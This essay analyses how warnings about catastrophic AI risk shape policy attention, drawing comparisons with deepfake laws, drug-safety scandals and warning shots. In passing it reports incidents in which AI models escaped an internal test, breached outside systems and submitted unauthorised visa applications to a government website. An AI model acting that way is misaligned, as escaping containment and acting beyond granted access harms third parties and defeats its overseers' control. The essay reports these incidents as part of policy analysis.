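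The companies' behaviour fits the accusation only in part. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, the bill that came closest to turning their warnings into legal duties, as would a company that wanted the prestige of building something dangerous without being regulated for it. But such a company would not have wanted the issue to get as far as a bill, and Clark's caution before Congress in 2025 is odd for a firm that profits from fear. Public fear has also become a problem for the companies. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in early 2026, only 26 percent viewed AI positively, and several chief executives told Axios privately that they were afraid of a movement to ban it.

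AlgorithmWatch also claims that talk of extinction displaced work on present harms, but this is hard to test. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on individual readers, but they did not study legislatures. There is at least no sign of displacement in the deepfake laws, most of which passed in 2024 and 2025.

The rival account is that experts raised an honest concern that the public already shared. The 2022 survey supports the claim about experts, because researchers answered it before ChatGPT existed and had little to gain from their answers. Hinton gave up a job and Coxon gave up shares, which people promoting a product don't usually do. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks.

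The weak point in this account is its claim that the public was already concerned. Pew's figures rose by 14 points in the same year that the letters and the news coverage appeared, so the public may have learned the concern from the experts or from ChatGPT. Even in 2026, hardly any voters made the issue a priority. The evidence fits best with donors having paid for the staff and proposals that were ready when attention came, and new capabilities and incidents having largely determined when it came. The companies' interests show most clearly in the details of the rules they ask for.

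### Attention without many rules

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones (Quartz (2026)). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

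The dispute may have lost the Senate its best chance of passing an AI bill that year. Newsquawk (2026), a financial headline service, relayed a report that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and other companies also objected to federal rules. Still, Anthropic had asked for regulation and was now helping to decide which rules could pass.

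In November, Amodei called for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company designs for its own advantage. By early December, Congress had passed neither this plan nor any of the year's bills on catastrophic risk.

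| Measure | Date | Legally binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Yes, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | No |
| EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk | Applied from August 2025 | Yes |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | No, because of the veto |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes, from January 2027 |
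| White House accord | September 2026 | No |
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in summer 2026 | Not unless Congress passes them |

The years of greatest attention produced mostly declarations, promises and bills. In 2025, when Washington was paying little attention to the subject, state legislatures passed the two American laws that remain. Because laws take time to pass, SB 53 is partly a result of the alarm of 2023, and the alarm of 2026 may still lead to a statute. House Democrats, for instance, were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber in November (IAPP).

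The accord has had some practical effect, although it is not law. In December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on standards that the White House had not yet set.

Public money has lagged even further behind. The Great American AI Act draft proposed $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, which received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. This would be a real change in priorities, but it is only a proposal. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, more than the draft would give the centre in a year. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour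 safety rules (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)).

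## What the findings mean for people who warn of catastrophic risk

The research on policy attention has practical lessons for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe and want governments to prevent it. Most of that research is about problems other than AI, so the lessons are less certain than the findings.

### Drafting a proposal before the event

Kingdon found that policy windows, the periods when a new policy can pass, close quickly, and that the proposals that pass usually existed beforehand. Advocates should therefore have a workable bill ready before anything goes wrong. Congress rewrote American drug law after two scandals 25 years apart, and both times a bill had already been drafted.

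In 1937 a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had stalled. That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, dissolved in a poison used as antifreeze. The company had tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). Congress passed the bill the next year, with a new requirement that companies prove a drug safe before selling it.

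The second scandal involved thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was poor. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects. It caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959, already had a bill to regulate the industry, but drug companies, the American Medical Association and members of his own party opposed it. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says that Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page in July 1962. Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris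 Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

But Kefauver did not get the law he had set out to pass. *Orphans in the Market* describes how Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, while FDA staff drafted new ones to prevent another thalidomide. A scandal mainly helps the parts of a bill that would have prevented it. If the first AI disaster is a cyberattack, clauses on cyberattacks will have the best chance of passing, and clauses on loss of control may be dropped.

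Stories like these can also mislead, because historians of a law look for the event that led to it, and fewer people study bills that were ready but failed anyway. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now commonly assert that new regulatory statutes follow crises or scandals. The DEFIANCE Act had a text, sponsors and several scandals, but the House still has not voted on it. Still, a draft bill takes little work, so it's worth having even if it only slightly improves the odds of passage.

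Other critics oppose any lawmaking in a crisis. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 drug laws "knee-jerk legislation" that tied drug development to animal tests, and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. That judgement is one-sided, since the 1962 law also led to controlled trials in people, which are still the standard. But the risk of panic is a reason to draft laws early, while critics have time to find the mistakes.

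### Why a warning shot may not help

People who work on AI policy often talk of a "warning shot", an event that reveals an extreme danger but does little enough damage that society can still respond. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what such an event would need. It has to happen early enough and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, rather than demand more AI as a defence. A policy response also has to be available.

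A pandemic that someone started with AI's help could easily fail this test. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and proving that a chatbot had advised the person who started a pandemic would be even harder than finding its origin. Governments might also respond by investing in AI to detect outbreaks and design vaccines.

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects similar trouble after a cyberattack that cuts off power. Investigators would discover AI's role much later, when officials had already tightened security at power stations and moved on. Leicht also thinks safeguards could stop casual misuse but not a determined group, in which case the first visible harm might be enormous. A lesser harm could also come first, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, and use up the public's initial alarm.

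*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to advanced AI, argues that an AI system whose failure people can contain is weaker than one that could kill everyone. Companies can therefore blame the failure on the system's stupidity and promise a smarter one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competing developers mathematically and concludes that a warning shot alone would not slow their race and could speed it up. In the model, a warning shot would help only if it led to rules that changed the developers' incentives, such as liability for damage.

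The history of nuclear accidents suggests that preparation matters at least as much as severity. *When have warning shots led to international…* compares several disasters. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to American reforms but no treaty. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the trust of both sides in the Cold War. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. This pattern is plausible but unproven, because the cases are few and were chosen partly because AI researchers often mention them.

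The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested these ideas. Two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that a kill switch solves the wrong problem. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for an internal test, and several security experts blamed poor containment rather than extraordinary AI. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others. The bill partly overlaps with these proposals, since it also requires large developers to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. But most existing and proposed rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and the breach began with an internal test.

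*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that nobody has to die before governments take catastrophic AI risk seriously. It reasons that politicians could safely wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, but an AI catastrophe would kill them too, and that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before the first explosion. A commenter replied that most people change such beliefs through vivid experience, not abstract predictions. Events since 2023 partly support both views. Officials paid attention without a single death, but they have mostly produced declarations and bills. Personal danger also doesn't reliably motivate politicians, given how slowly Congress has moved on sexual deepfakes that target its own members.

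Anyone who says they will act after a warning shot should say in advance what event would count as one. Otherwise, as *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out, the term is circular, because people recognise a warning shot by whether it convinced them, and they can always wait for a more convincing one.

### Joining forces with campaigns on present harms

Advocates also have to decide whether to work with people who campaign on discrimination, deepfakes or job loss. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for a coalition whose members support the same policies for different reasons. It warns that if the two camps treat attention as zero-sum, both may lose credibility. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present-day systems can worsen existing threats to humanity.

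Leicht sees a coalition as insurance because nobody knows which harm will alarm the public first. If it is unemployment, officials will consult unions and employers rather than AI safety groups. The defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 supports this view, since a campaign that focused mostly on children and performers also preserved California's power to regulate catastrophic risk.

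The argument for staying separate is that a broad coalition makes the aim less clear. A ban on undressing apps does nothing to keep an advanced model under control, and legislators who have just passed one may feel they have dealt with AI. Joining with allies can also mean taking on their opponents. In the state bills that Jacobson and colleagues studied, provisions on racial bias divided the parties, and fear of extinction is already becoming more common among liberals but not among conservatives. There are also old quarrels between the two camps, and many campaigners on present harms distrust the safety groups.

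Cooperating on particular measures avoids most of these problems. An incident-reporting law can cover both a chatbot that harms a child and a model that escapes from a test, so people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophic risk can both support it without adopting each other's whole programme. A joint campaign is less useful when a measure serves only one group. Keeping quiet about extinction to preserve attention for present harms also seems unnecessary, judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on readers.

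### Choosing who speaks

Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, and so did Schiff and Schiff in their emails to legislators. Advice about who should deliver a warning is therefore based on individual cases.

Company staff know the technology and sometimes give up money to speak. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley used recent warnings about extinction to support an inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A week later, in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, Carson (2026) urged Congress to listen to company staff. But these warnings can sound like advertising. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection headlined its story *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026). Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps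 sell its products. Staff are more credible when they ask for rules their employer opposes.

Victims have a different kind of authority. After the 1937 drug poisonings, a mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's death and pleaded for controls on such drugs. People who warn of catastrophic risk have no such witnesses to the harm they fear. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's suicide can testify about that harm, but presenting their loss as evidence of extinction risk would misuse it and be easy to rebut.

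The thalidomide case suggests how scientists and officials can help each other. In 1962 Helen Taussig, a cardiologist who had seen the birth defects in Europe, described them to Congress, but the press lost interest after a couple of reports. The story of Kelsey, an official who had resisted a company's pressure, made headlines around the world. Both accounts described the same danger, but a senator's staff also promoted Kelsey's story and a newspaper ran it on the front page.

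Security officials can reach politicians who distrust regulation, but they tend to draw attention to foreign rivals. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that members at a September hearing on rogue AI disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead. Being familiar to politicians may matter more than being famous. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm advises building relationships with legislative staff over years, because members of Congress take cues from people they already trust. This advice is more believable because, in Zelizer's experiment, state legislators took cues from well-informed colleagues.

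### When the warning does not come true

Forecasts that AI would wreck the 2024 elections failed, and people who remember them may discount the next warning. How much they should discount it depends on what the forecasters said. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance of an AI disaster is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Five years without a disaster would have a 59 percent chance under the higher estimate and a 99.5 percent chance under the lower one, so after five such years the reader's confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50 percent to 37 percent. Those years would be some evidence against the higher estimate but far from a refutation, whereas they would prove wrong a forecaster who had said that disaster was certain within five years.

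Five quiet years are even weaker evidence against the warnings if the warnings led to safeguards. If those safeguards halved the risk, the reader's confidence should fall only to about 44 percent. But the public sees the same five quiet years whether the safeguards worked or the danger never existed. Successful precautions therefore remove the evidence that they were needed, which is called the prevention paradox.

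The paradox did not apply to Kelsey because other countries had approved thalidomide. Americans could compare the thousands of affected children abroad with the 17 cases in the United States, some caused by drugs parents brought home and others by samples the company had given to doctors. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no unprotected country for comparison.

Near misses are a partial substitute for actual disasters. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and how banking rules use data on them to manage risk. Leicht doubts that near misses have much political effect, but one in October 2026 had some. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website.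 Nobody was harmed. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and appointed an official to design the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

Advocates can protect their credibility by giving a probability and a date, and by saying beforehand what would lower their estimate. Many careful forecasts may attract less attention than confident ones, but Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, "above 10 percent", made news in 2026, and it won't become false if the decade passes safely.

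### Building on existing law

States acted quickly on sexual deepfakes largely because they could extend laws they already had. Some people are now trying to apply existing laws to advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Liu reports that at the Senate hearing the next day, Hawley proposed applying the ordinary principle that "if you break it, you pay for it", and the law professor Paul Ohm said existing laws might offer some ways to do that.

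The sulfanilamide case shows how unreliable an old law can be when officials stretch it. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover the medicine. Liability is also limited, because it makes companies pay after the harm is done, and no company could compensate millions of families.

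Modest measures can also become symbolic. A legislature that has passed a reporting rule may consider the matter closed, especially if nobody has the staff to read the reports. In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Herder (2023) warns of a related mistake in drug regulation, where reforms that focus on one notorious drug can miss the institutional problem behind it.

One way to judge a modest law is by whether it gives an official the power to refuse. Under the 1938 act, a new drug went on sale automatically unless the FDA acted on the application within 60 days. The act required no proof that drugs worked, but it let Kelsey send an application back, and her refusals kept thalidomide off the American market. The incident practices that American agencies published for AI developers in October 2026 are voluntary and give no official such a power. Europe's rules seem to have had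 more effect on disclosure, since OpenAI reported the July breach to the EU's AI Office, while American state laws may be poorly suited to such events (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that American states should protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

### Where deepfakes stop being a useful comparison

Elliston Berry could tell a senator what had happened to her and how long the deepfake images of her had stayed online. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to testify or pass a law. Campaigners against deepfakes could also learn from each failed bill and try again, as people could after an AI disaster that humanity survived.

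The opponents also differ. Several large platforms supported the duty to remove forged nudes, whereas rules on catastrophic risk could delay the main product of some of the world's richest companies. The closest precedent may be the ozone layer. Scientists identified the danger in 1974, and the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped end the resistance, but so did the profitable substitutes that DuPont, a leading producer of the harmful chemicals, had developed. Developers of advanced AI have no obvious substitute to sell.

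The deepest difference between catastrophic risk and sexual deepfakes is that people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, while everyone accepts that the deepfakes exist. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who have spoken publicly about AI risk, found that some argued humanity reacts only to immediate crises and so will act too late. Others attributed the fear of AI to science fiction, or to men's anxiety about losing status to a smarter machine. When each side explains the other's view by its psychology, a new incident is unlikely to bring them to agree. Campaigners who copy the deepfake strategy of presenting one victim and one quick remedy will therefore leave the main dispute unresolved.

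### Present suffering or expected harm

The advice so far assumes that catastrophic risk deserves more attention, which many critics deny. They argue that people who are already suffering, such as a woman in a forged video or a family wrongly accused of fraud, have a claim on the government now. Officials can check whether a remedy helped these people, but not whether a policy cut the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1. Critics also object that if officials multiply a guessed probability by eight billion lives, almost any guess will outweigh all the harms they can count, which lets whoever supplies the guess set the priorities.

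*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that talk of extinction helps companies raise money and lets them call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. Well-meaning academics can serve these interests without intending to. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups' focus on extinction increases investment in a digital economy whose injustices fall on the global South, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". On this view, an accurate warning could still be unjust if people who are already being harmed have to wait while others prepare for the predicted catastrophe.

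Defenders of the warnings answer that a catastrophe would also harm actual people. If it came within ten years, most of its victims would be people alive today, and many would live in poor countries. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature* against talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argues that society should care about both and that good regulation has to deal with both. As its title suggests, the larger a possible loss is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious study, which is also why people insure their houses against fire.

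*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim of distraction into steps. For example, a critic who says that talk of extinction leads to hype has to show that hype has increased, that this talk caused the increase, and that the hype draws effort away from present harms. The paper raises doubts about each step, though it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a real distraction. It is still unsettled whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

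Knowing whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms would not settle the moral question of which to prioritize. Suppose a government has $10 million to spend. It could almost certainly spare 1,000 people from sexual deepfake abuse, or it could pay for tests that reduce the chance of a disaster killing 100 million people by one in a million. The tests would save 100 lives on average, and many people would choose them. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the tests would save a tenth of a life on average, and preventing the abuse is clearly the better choice. The available evidence can't establish which figure is right.

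"Why not both?" is therefore a better answer for a whole government than for a committee with little time. A government can fund tests of advanced AI and also set aside a fixed minimum for people AI is already harming, which new alarms about the future could not reduce. That would address the critics' complaint more directly than assuring them that there is enough attention for everyone.
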